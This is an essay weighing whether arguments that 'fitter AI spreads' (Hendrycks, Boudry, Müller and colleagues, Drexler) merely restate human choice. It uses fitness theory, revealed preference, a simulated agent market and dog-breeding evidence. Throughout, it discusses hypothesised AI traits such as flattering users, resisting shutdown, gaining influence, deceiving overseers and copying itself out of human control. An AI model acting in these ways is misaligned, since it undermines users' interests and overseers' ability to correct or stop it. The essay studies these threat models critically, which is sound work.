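# Whether "fitter AI spreads" only restates what people choose

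## Selection arguments about AI and the charge that they are empty

A selection argument about artificial intelligence predicts what AI systems will be like from how they multiply. Developers build many systems. Some win users and become the basis for later systems, others disappear, and over time the population comes to resemble the winners. The novelist Samuel Butler was speculating about the evolution of machines as early as 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Today selection arguments are mostly about risk. If deceptive systems, or systems that are hard to switch off, multiply faster than docile ones, they may end up running much of the economy even though nobody intended that. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks set out the argument in detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

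Critics reply that AI systems do not reproduce on their own. People decide which ones to buy, keep, copy and improve, so "fitter AI spreads" means only that people get the AI they choose. Whether this reply works depends on what "fit" and "choose" mean. Philosophers of biology have long argued over whether "survival of the fittest" has any content, and economists have had much the same argument over "people choose what they prefer".

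### What natural selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The principles do not require genes, or even living things. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this summary as perhaps the most commonly cited. In a later version, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin called the conditions necessary as well as sufficient and said that any trait that meets them "may be expected to evolve".

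To see how the conditions could apply to AI, suppose a company publishes the weights of a coding assistant, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Two firms adapt it, one training its version to ask before deleting files and the other training its version to press ahead. These two versions are variants. When a customer installs one of them unchanged on a new server, the installed model is a copy. A descendant is a later system that inherits something from an earlier one but also differs from it, such as a model trained from the old weights, on the old model's outputs, or with the same data and methods. Hendrycks counts all of these as inheritance, even when developers train a new model from scratch, because they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. A lineage is a series of systems connected by such inheritance.

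"Spread" can therefore mean growth in use, in copies or in descendants, and one can grow without the others. A closed model may have a vast number of users but leave no descendants when its maker drops it, while an open model with few users may become the starting point for hundreds of others. Lineages can also cross between companies. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which abandoned Internet Explorer for Edge, a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a rival's product. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that when developers share improvements across lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection in the ordinary sense applies less well.

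The conditions also have a mathematical counterpart, on which Hendrycks relies to carry Darwinism beyond biology. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. In a simple notation it reads:

Δz = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w · d) / W

Here Δz is the change in the population's average score on some trait from one generation to the next. A system with score z leaves w successors, W is the average of w, and d is the difference between the system's score and the average score of its successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when high scorers leave more successors than low scorers. The second term, where E is the average over the population, captures imperfect inheritance.

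Suppose half the assistants in a population flatter their users (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0), and copying is exact, so the second term is zero. If each flattering assistant leaves three copies and each plain one leaves one, W is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the average score rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The equation holds whatever the reason for the link between the trait and the number of copies, so the arithmetic is the same whether users enjoyed the flattery or a phone maker happened to pre-install the flattering version.

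### From selection to selfish machines

Hendrycks first argues that AI development meets the conditions for selection. Individuals want assistants fitted to their personal needs, militaries want defence systems, and corporations want profit. He therefore expects that many different AI systems will exist side by side, that later ones will resemble earlier ones, and that people or other AI systems will copy some more than others. He concludes that some kind of selection is assured and that only its intensity is uncertain.

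Competition makes the selection pressure intense. Businesses that hand more of their work to AI will outperform those that keep human labour, much as a clothing company with industrial looms beats one that uses manual looms. Developers who take shortcuts on safety may gain an edge over those who do not. Pace also matters because evolution depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass in minutes once AI systems develop their successors. Slow adaptation, few distinct systems or weak competition would each reduce the pressure. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop it.

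Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour, intended or not, that increases the propagation of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. For AI, he lists traits that might arise independently in many systems. One is being useful, and another is merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A third is resistance to shutdown, since operators will more readily drop a system that is simple to deactivate than one built into their daily operations. A fourth is gaining influence and resources, which can help a system serve its creator better and also press people to keep using it.

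He infers from this that the most influential AI agents of the future will tend to be selfish. He grants that altruistic systems might be the fittest, or that people might forever control which systems are fittest, but he considers both unlikely by default.

The step from selection to selfishness is the part of this argument that needs the most support. It is hard to dispute that AI meets the three conditions, but this establishes little because the conditions are so easy to meet. Hendrycks's own table of things that meet them includes musical genres, car designs and legal systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI satisfies the minimal definition but still reject the conclusion. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development so far looks more like domestication, in which people control which animals breed.

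Part of that move is true by definition. If a selfish trait is one that increases a system's propagation, and selection is whatever makes some systems propagate more than others, then selection almost has to favour selfish traits. The substantive claim is that propagation will come at people's expense. The examples are very broad. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves a worker without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, extends the label to AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. In both cases somebody probably paid for the system because of what it could do. A sceptic may fairly ask whether "selfish" here describes a product that its buyers wanted and other people had reason to fear.

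### Natural and artificial selection

Hendrycks foresaw part of this objection. One might think that AI developers practise artificial selection, as a farmer does by breeding from the woolliest sheep. In a technical appendix, he explains why his main text doesn't distinguish artificial from natural selection. He argues that the people nominally in control often have little room to choose, and that most of what they select depends on what keeps them competitive rather than on what improves safety most, so it differs from what they would ideally select. He sees no obstacle to calling the process natural selection when someone modifies an AI system to make it more competitive, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself".

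The appendix also explains why deliberate selection against selfish traits might fail. Training that penalises selfish behaviour has limited effect on a system that recognises its situation and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. A rival developer may build the more selfish and more competitive version anyway. And once people depend on a system, they may no longer be able to do without it.

This reasoning relabels choice as natural selection and also makes a claim about how people choose. If any choice under competitive pressure counts as natural selection, then so does almost every purchase in a market, and "natural selection shapes AI" is compatible with buyers getting exactly what they want. Godfrey-Smith's remark gives little help here. A biologist tracking the traits of a flock may not care whether a farmer or a wolf removed the weaker animals, but someone asking whether the farmer got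 what he wanted has to care. Hendrycks's further claim is that choosers, meaning the users, buyers and developers whose decisions make an AI system spread or disappear, pick systems under pressure that they would not ideally pick. That claim has content because it could be false, but his appendix asserts it more than it demonstrates it.

### Survival of the survivors

In his main text, Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation. Taken literally, this definition invites a familiar objection to Darwin's theory, whose success as an explanation depends on what "fitness" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness. Pence and Ramsey describe this objection, usually called the tautology problem. If biologists define fitness by actual evolutionary outcomes, fitness cannot also cause those outcomes, and "the survival of the fittest"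 becomes "the survival of those that survive". Likewise, if an AI assistant counts as fit because it has many users, its fitness cannot explain why it has them.

The standard reply dates from the late 1970s, when Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed the propensity interpretation. On their account, fitness is a disposition, a probabilistic tendency to leave offspring that an organism has because of its traits and its environment. A disposition can go unfulfilled, as when a soluble sugar lump stays in a sealed jar and never dissolves. Similarly, the fitter of two animals may die first because a tree falls on it. Since fitness in this sense can fail to match the outcome, the claim that the fitter type did better could have been false.

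Applied to AI, the reply is that a system's fitness is its tendency to spread in a given environment, which can differ from how much it actually spreads. For example, the better and cheaper of two assistants may be fitter but still lose to the other because its maker collapses in a lawsuit unrelated to the product. Biologists call change through this kind of luck "drift", and it has a larger effect in smaller populations. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so we should expect luck to account for a fair share of which lineages survive, and be cautious about inferring a system's fitness from its market share.

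*Fitness as a Function* contains the objection to this reply that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points towards an explanation. Sober (2001) recounts in *Two Faces of Fitness* that Beatty and Finsen (Susan Mills under a later name), who had supported the reply, themselves "turn critics". One difficulty he discusses is why fitness should concern the expected number of offspring in only one generation. This matters in practice for AI, since a model that is used enormously this year may have a poor chance of leaving descendants.

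The charge of emptiness is fair when applied to the bare word "fitness", because a system's tendency to succeed explains little about why it succeeds. The charge is weaker against a claim that names a trait and an environment, such as "assistants that flatter keep more of their users than assistants that do not". A company could test that claim by randomly assigning users to the two kinds of assistant. Hendrycks's appendix supports this stronger reading with conditions he takes from Godfrey-Smith. The trait must vary with the amount of information that individuals leave behind, and the trait itself must be part of the cause of that link. Flattery that spread only because a phone maker happened to pre-install a flattering assistant would satisfy the Price equation but fail the causal condition. His argument can therefore escape the tautology charge if we read it using the conditions in the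 appendix instead of the definition in the main text. This reading leaves open where the tendency to succeed comes from, and for a commercial AI system a large part of the answer may be that people like it.

### Choosing what one prefers

Economists met a similar problem in explaining what people buy. They had traditionally appealed to utility, an inner quantity that nobody can observe. By 1938 a newer theory had replaced amounts of utility with rankings, but Paul Samuelson complained that year that even this theory based its assumptions about people's inner scales on introspection or circular argument. He proposed starting with the choices themselves. Someone who takes x when y was available has revealed a preference for x over y, and inferring preferences from choices is now called revealed preference. Its best-known rule is the weak axiom. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya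 Sen* explains that, under this rule, someone who has chosen x when y was available cannot choose y on another occasion when x is also available.

If "she prefers x" means only "she chooses x", then "people choose what they prefer" is true no matter what anyone does. The suspicion that the theory is empty in this way is older than its sophisticated versions. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard reports Sweezy's objection to the maxim that each man acts as he desires, which is that the action is the only evidence for the desire that is supposed to explain it. Rothbard answered that human action, unlike the motion of physical bodies, is motivated by nature, so an observer may deduce the particular desire from the act. This answer establishes that some desire lies behind every act, but it gives no way to discover that an observer has inferred the wrong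 one.

Amartya Sen made the criticism famous in two papers, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports his argument that saying behaviour "reveals" a preference presupposes an inner state for it to reveal. Whether a particular act expresses that state is then an empirical question, because the person may be acting strategically or hiding what she wants. In Sen's best-known example, a guest leaves the last apple for the others, though she may want it very much. If she takes the apple on an evening when she is alone, her choices violate the weak axiom when the options are described simply as "apple" and "no apple", although only the company has changed. According to an abstract of *Rational Fools*, Sen calls the wider habit "definitional egoism", meaning that the theorist portrays people as self-seeking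 maximisers while requiring only that their choices be consistent.

The theory is not wholly empty, because it still requires choices to be consistent, and they can fail to be. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that contemporary versions of the theory partly avoid Sen's criticism. He holds that the criticism still applies outside the restricted areas of consumer choice and market dynamics, especially where preferences are incomplete or agency exists at several levels. Some decisions to adopt AI fit this description. When a hospital buys a system for writing up patient notes, the managers who sign the contract, the doctors who use the system and the hospital as an institution may each have different preferences, and a single purchase cannot reveal them all.

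The usual repair resembles the one for fitness. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. A preference of this kind can exist without a matching choice. If a diner who dislikes cream orders a soup because she wrongly believes it contains none, she has chosen something she does not prefer. On this account, "she chose it because she preferred it" is a causal claim that can be tested against evidence about what she believed and what else she could have had.

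### Both definitions at once

Suppose an assistant that flatters its users gains ten million of them. If fitness means how widely a system spreads, and preference means what people choose, then gaining those users makes the assistant both fit and preferred. "Fitter AI spreads because people prefer it" is then true of the flattering assistant, and would have been equally true of a blunt one if it had gained the users instead. Hendrycks therefore cannot base a warning on this claim. It should not reassure his critics either, because it gives no reason to think that the ten million users are getting what they want.

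On the stronger definitions, the assistant's traits give it some tendency to spread, and the wants and beliefs of those who choose it give them some tendency to pick it. Is the assistant's tendency to spread anything more than their tendency to pick it? If not, does picking it show that they want what they get?

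## The argument that AI fitness is nothing but human choice

A sceptic about selection arguments can make the reduction claim, which says that an AI system's fitness is nothing more than people's tendency to choose it. The claim is attractive because particular decisions lie behind the success of almost any assistant on sale. A developer released it, a firm bought licences for its staff, and a user who tried it once came back. Once those decisions are listed, there may seem to be nothing left for selection to explain.

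### From fitness to preference

Spelled out, the reduction claim is a chain:

1. A fitter AI system is one that spreads more.
2. An AI system that spreads more is one that people choose more.
3. An AI system that people choose more is one that people prefer more.

It follows that fitter AI is preferred AI, and a warning about fitter AI becomes a warning that people will get what they prefer.

The first link in this chain is true by definition if fitness means degree of propagation, and the last is if preference means choice. Neither definition establishes that the systems that spread are the ones people choose. That depends on how each system came to have its users, copies or descendants, and it can be false.

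A computer virus may reach a million machines whose owners never chose it and would pay to be rid of it. Somebody opened the attachment, but if that counts as choosing the virus, and people prefer what they choose, then the victims preferred to have their machines infected. If "choose" is stretched to cover every copy, "prefer" no longer has any connection to what people want.

AI systems can also spread without their users choosing them. When a phone maker pre-installs an assistant, it makes that choice for the phone's owner. When a company trains a new model on text from the web, an older model may have produced some of that text. The new model can then pick up the older one's tendencies, which makes it a descendant, even though nobody at the company chose the older model as a parent.

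### A market with no customers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a market in which AI agents multiplied without anybody picking them. Each run had 20 agents, which all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. The agents worked on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

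Under one payment rule, a wrong answer cost 500 units and answer length didn't matter. Under the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (word fragment) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. A new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the system prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule or whether their answers were right.

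When wrong answers cost money, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. When tokens cost money, agents went from writing 309 tokens a problem to 160, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had put a price on accuracy in that market, but it fell because the model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a problem lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. Pilgrim and colleagues also removed agents at random in one version, to check whether rewording the prompts was enough to lower accuracy. Accuracy in that version drifted upwards, though not by a statistically significant amount.

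In this market, spread depended on a payment rule and a replacement procedure, and no customer chose anything. A defender of the reduction claim can correctly reply that the researchers chose the payment rule, and in a real business somebody also decides how to charge for computing. But choosing a rule is different from choosing the systems that do well under it. The first system prompt described a service that answers arithmetic questions, and a buyer of such a service is very unlikely to want one that is wrong nine times in ten.

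The experiment is better evidence that this can happen than that it often will. The simulation left out customers' ability to check a few sums and go elsewhere, which real customers could do. The more easily buyers can check the quality they care about, the less the result applies to them.

### What being preferred would have to mean

People's choices probably do account for much of the spread of most commercial AI. But if "preferred" means only "chosen", the fact that people preferred the winning systems doesn't show that those systems are good for anyone. That fact is reassuring only if "preferred" means something like "good by the chooser's own standards". No definition can guarantee that people prefer what they choose in that sense, because that is an empirical claim about particular people and what they knew when they chose.

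A student might use an assistant every evening to write her essays, though she most wants to pass an exam in June, which she will sit without the assistant. The assistant serves that goal if she learns from reading the essays, but not if she stops learning. Her choices up to June could be the same either way, so we cannot tell from them whether the assistant is serving her goal.

People who say that users decide which AI spreads may therefore mean quite different things:

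- **Choice defines fitness.** To call an AI system fit is just to say that people choose it. No observation could count against this, and it supports no forecast.
- **Choice causes spread.** People's decisions make some systems multiply and others disappear. This could be false. If a system went on multiplying after its users, buyers and developers had all tried to stop it, their choices would not be what was driving it.
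- **Choice makes spread benign.** Because people do the choosing, the systems that win are good for them. This needs people's choices to cause the spread, and it also needs the choosers to know roughly what they are getting and to be able to refuse it.

Only the last of these claims would answer a warning about AI, but the usual evidence bears on just the causal one. Sales figures and release decisions can show that people's choices drive a product's spread, but they could show the same for a harmful product such as cigarettes.

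### AI that evolves to please

The economist Tyler Cowen answered Hendrycks in a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where biologists and economists would build a model, and he named two things the model should include. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He inferred that "at least for a while, AIs will evolve to please us". Second, people can set terms for AI systems, as employers do for employees, and may stop investing in systems that shirk.

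Cowen claims that choice causes spread, but only for a time. He leaves open whether the result will be benign, and he thinks it is unclear what pleasing us will mean in the long run. Some people might want ruthless agents, though he doesn't look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants. For him, the main question is whether a decentralised system of such choices would stay tolerably cooperative, and he wants a model to find out. He would have no reason to want one if he thought claims about AI selection were empty. Pilgrim and colleagues' market does not meet his request because it omits the human choices he wanted in it.

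The computer scientist Pedro Domingos put the optimistic view more strongly in 2015, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. He wrote that a learned system that failed to do what we want "would be severely unfit and soon die out", while systems with even a slight edge in serving us better would multiply. As a causal claim, this is plausible wherever people can tell which system serves them better. But it also suggests that the winners really are better for us. That needs a separate argument, because people keep the systems that seem to serve them, as the student's assistant does.

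*The Resource Frame* (2026), by the researcher Eric Drexler, explicitly separates the causal claim from the reassuring one. Drexler argues that intuitions about living creatures mislead people about AI. In nature, an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every surviving lineage has self-preservation built in. In machine learning, developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for how well they perform on tasks, not for the system's own survival. Drexler thinks this process resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild.

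Drexler doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says developers optimise systems for their *perceived* value, and he worries most about evolution towards pleasing humans "with catastrophic consequences", by which he means damage to people's agency, capability, judgment and values. His model is social media, where companies tuned algorithms for engagement. The algorithms did what they were selected to do and, he says, produced addiction and polarisation. He treats these harms as established without offering measurements, and leaves it to other essays to explain how giving people what they want could be catastrophic. The essay is better at giving reasons to expect systems that please people than at showing how much harm they will do.

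### Domestication and going feral

Boudry and Friederich give the most detailed comparison with breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction and so decide which genes reach the next generation. Animals that escape this control go feral. Domestication is a matter of degree. Most house cats roam unsupervised and choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as at most partly domesticated.

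By this test, current AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes. AI systems would become feral if they began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such copying would be dangerous if the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. They add that even a system outside human control might not evolve blindly, since a sufficiently intelligent one could plan its successors.

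Breeding can produce the opposite of what natural selection tends to produce. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they often kill a dog that attacks a person, or at least keep it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do much the same to AI systems that seem selfish or deceitful, which would put those systems at a disadvantage, other things being equal.

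But they warn that "'domesticated' should not be equated with 'safe.'" Even if an army completely controls the reproduction of AI systems it breeds to be lethal, the systems are still lethal. They accept that choice causes the spread of AI at present, but they reject any general claim that choice makes it benign, because that depends on what the breeders want.

### Whether the genes of spaniels are selfish

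Boudry and Friederich also object to calling AI systems "selfish" when people do the selecting. The word comes from the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist Richard Dawkins made popular. Biologists who take this view can treat a gene as if it were trying to get itself copied, and explain an organism's traits as means to that end. This is a metaphor, since genes have no desires, and a "selfish" gene may make an animal behave generously towards its kin.

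Boudry and Friederich call the metaphor gratuitous when it is applied to breeding, as in the claim that the genes of cocker spaniels trick people into copying them by growing floppy ears. People breed dogs with floppy ears because they find the ears cute, and this fully explains why the genes spread. The metaphor is useful mainly where no intentional agent does the selecting. By the same reasoning, if an AI system multiplies because users like it, saying that it exploits them adds nothing to the explanation.

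This redundancy argument is sound. If users' tastes fully explain why an assistant spread, calling the assistant a selfish replicator adds nothing to the explanation. But the argument doesn't establish whether the users are better off. Someone may smoke simply because he enjoys it, and smoking may still harm him.

Boudry and Friederich also make an exception that matters for AI. They think it can be very useful to ask what helps a song, ritual or belief spread when people copy it without much reflection, especially if it is bad for the people who carry it. Their examples include addictions, superstitions and fads. So the redundancy argument is weaker for users who habitually leave an assistant running than for a hospital that compares several systems over a month and picks one. It would help to know how much AI use is of each kind.

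Each of these writers makes a claim about what people select for, and each claim could prove wrong. None of them says that claims about AI selection are tautologies, and none of the sceptics defends the view that choice simply defines fitness, though their reply can be read that way.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the debate with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warned that AI systems may soon emerge whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

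Maarten Boudry replied in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. Both sides accept that selection alone does not make AI dangerous, and that it matters who controls reproduction. They disagree about how close AI has come to escaping that control.

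Genetic algorithms, which programmers have used since the 1960s, are a clear case of breeding. Programmers set a problem, and the computer generates varied solutions and builds new ones from the best scorers. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites and evolutionary arms races have appeared among these programs, all within a confined computer system.

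The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents improve the system's own coding abilities, and Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on them largely determines which agents leave descendants. He also quotes the chatbot Claude, which compared the machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

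He is right that people set the criterion, but they sometimes control more than that and sometimes less. A hospital that compares systems before buying picks one directly. In the simulated arithmetic market, the researchers wrote a payment rule and left the selection to bankruptcies. Domingos also imagined a case in which people do little more than build the arena. An army that wants better soldiers puts a wall round a jungle and a robot factory, robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners get to make more robots like themselves. The army doesn't decide which robots win. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a truly Darwinian tournament. Human intention is present in all these cases, but the further it is from the decision about which system to copy, the less we can infer from it about what the copies will be like.

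### Whether intelligence changes the comparison

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animals is falsely reassuring, because breeders selected for traits that didn't weaken their control over the animals. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, didn't make them better at escaping. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this with AI, where developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control.

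Boudry answers that making an AI more capable does not make it want to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and although the machines now beat every grandmaster, they are no harder to switch off. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example supports his point about motives but is less informative about ability. A chess program can only choose moves on a board, however strong it becomes. An agent that writes software and deals with people has abilities that would help it evade control if it ever tried to. Müller and colleagues have good reason to expect that breeding for intelligence will make control harder to enforce, but they would need a further argument to show that it makes AI systems more likely to resist.

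### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy and modify it cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions survive. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still human selection. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from countless decisions by thousands of people who followed no common plan and often did not mean to change the breed. Darwin called this last case "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Boudry adds that people's varied tastes, which have produced many kinds of dog, should also make AI less likely to converge on a single type, such as the selfish and domineering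 one.

Whether varied tastes protect people depends on how much those tastes overlap. Dog breeds differ in size and shape because owners wanted different things, but nearly all are tamer than wolves because nearly every owner wanted a tame dog. If AI companion companies all need users to keep returning, they might converge on whatever brings users back, even if they agree on nothing else.

A single breeder can also end an unwanted trait by not breeding from the animals that carry it, but a crowd of selectors lacks that power. Once copies of a model are public, its developer can't recall them, and a trait that most people reject survives as long as a few people keep copying models that have it. People collectively control the model's reproduction, but no individual or body can stop it. Boudry can still call this domestication, since a person is behind every copy, but it gives less assurance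 than a farmer's control over livestock. According to the summary from Szathmáry's institute, he and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### Whether selection for engagement is breeding

The sharpest disagreement is over what happens to AI after it leaves its developer. Müller and colleagues argue that even if firms select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality or the ability to get past filters, which can bring "selfish" traits back. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high.

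Boudry accepts that selection for engagement may cause social harm but denies that this selection is blind. He says people with bad intentions breed such systems for traits they value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be appealing and addictive. He attributes the harm to human aims such as profit. He thinks that saying the cannabis plant manipulates its growers repeats the mistake made about spaniels.

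Boudry is right if the test is who controls reproduction. A platform that keeps the versions of its assistant with the longest sessions is breeding assistants, and it could stop. But at least two kinds of people are choosing. The platform's managers choose the measure, and users determine which versions score well on it by staying or leaving. The managers may get the profit they want, but each user gets an assistant that other users found hard to leave, which may or may not be what she wants. This can happen without bad intent, since the managers may think long sessions mean customers are satisfied and may not know which trait of the winning version keeps people there.

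Boudry can win the argument over the word "breeding" without showing that people who use the assistant are better off. He doesn't claim that they are, and his own example, tobacco, harms its users. Müller and colleagues would have to show not only that an assistant is engaging, but that the traits that hold users' attention also work against the users or help the system escape control. Sugar beet is a weak example of this, since it grows only where a farmer plants it, however much sugar people breed into it.

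### The reply and the rejoinder

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case with an answer from the original authors, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) says that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, partly because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour. They also describe a route out of the breeder scenario. Deception gives an AI system leverage over people, and that leverage can extend its abilities, which might come to include copying itself with inherited variation. The authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other machines to do so, but they grant that this self-copying isn't yet a product of evolution.

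These experiments bear on whether choice causes spread, because a system that can copy itself onto another machine could multiply without anyone deciding on each copy. For selection to take over, the copies would also have to survive outside the laboratory, differ from one another and pass on their differences. The reply includes no case in which all of this happened together.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that what looks like deception in language models lacks the feedback that makes deception useful in nature. A moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more offspring, so the spread of its genes depends partly on the deception. He says the future propagation of a deployed language model doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that deception seems to harm a model's prospects because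 AI companies retrain against it. If companies retrain the models they catch, a model's prospects depend partly on whether they catch it. His demand for evidence in the earlier essay is fairer. He wrote that a Darwinian account of deceptive AI would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with the trait inherited and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place.

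The two sides still agree on one policy. Boudry endorses the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, although he expects that some will eventually escape and that defenders will contain them, as they do computer viruses. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model has acquired enough capacity to evolve to warrant controls. Such an assessment might detect an agent that copies itself between servers, but it would not be designed to determine whether an assistant benefits the people who freely renew it every month.

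## What selection by choosers can predict

Even if every copy of every AI system exists because somebody chose it, a selection account could be informative by making predictions about the chosen systems that might turn out to be false. Animal breeding is a good place to look for such predictions, because breeders decide which animals reproduce and researchers can measure the results.

### What breeders did not ask for

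In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin contrasted unconscious selection with methodical selection. A methodical breeder has "a distinct object in view", such as a new strain better than anything else in the country. Darwin's example of unconscious selection is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can, and then breeds from his own best dogs without meaning to alter the breed. If enough owners do this for long enough, the breed changes.

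Such an owner could explain why he kept a particular dog but might have no idea what pointers will be like in a century. Someone who knew which traits owners favoured, and how closely puppies take after their parents, could forecast this. The forecast would be about human choices, but none of the people choosing would have made it.

Selection can also change traits that nobody favours. In a correlated response, a trait changes because it comes together with one that breeders select. Darwin discussed the general topic in his chapter on domestication. In Darwin Online's *Variation Under Domestication*, which compares the editions, the chapter heading is "Correlation of Growth" up to 1866 and "Correlated Variation" from 1869.

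Short-muzzled dogs are a well-measured example. Breeders have selected pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs for flat faces, which appeal to people because they look young and rather human. The facial bones became shorter, but the tongue, soft palate and other soft tissue did not shrink in proportion and can block the airway. Vets call the resulting disorder brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). Affected dogs have trouble exercising, overheat easily and sometimes collapse.

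Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, measured 700 dogs of 97 breeds at a veterinary referral hospital. They divided each dog's muzzle length by the length of its head from the eyes to the back of the skull. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio below 0.1 had brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), and no dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more had it.

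Some of these dogs had come to the hospital because of their breathing, so the percentages may be too high for pets in general. But Packer and colleagues also examined 154 short-muzzled dogs from outside the hospital, mostly from breeders, and found nearly the same relationship. For a dog of no particular breed with a ratio of 0.1 and a neck of 20 centimetres, their model gave a risk of 0.69 with the hospital data and 0.68 with the second group's data. At a ratio of 0.2, the figures were 0.31 and 0.32.

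A later study by Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, examined 898 dogs of 14 breeds. Muzzle ratio, narrow nostrils and excess weight together accounted for only 20% of the variation in whether a dog had BOAS. King Charles spaniels had less of it than their very flat faces would suggest. The link between muzzle length and BOAS within a breed also differs from breed to breed. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* covered pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, and found that muzzle ratio was associated with the disorder in only one of these breeds, and only weakly. In *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, dogs with shorter muzzles clearly had it more often.

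Muzzle length is a poor guide to whether a particular pug is ill, but across breeds the disorder is much more common in those with the flattest faces. These studies compared living dogs and did not follow a breed through generations of selection. The claim that breeding for shorter muzzles leads to more breathing disorders could still have been false, and the evidence supports it. It is also compatible with people having chosen which pugs to breed, since they chose flat faces and few of them can have wanted a dog that struggles to breathe.

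Choosers can miss a side effect even when they can observe it. Packer and colleagues report that BOAS, a breathing disorder in flat-faced dogs, often goes unnoticed because owners think its signs are normal for the breed. In earlier work they cite, all the affected dogs snored audibly, compared with 21% of the unaffected ones, so owners could hear a sign of the disorder even if they didn't recognise it as a problem.

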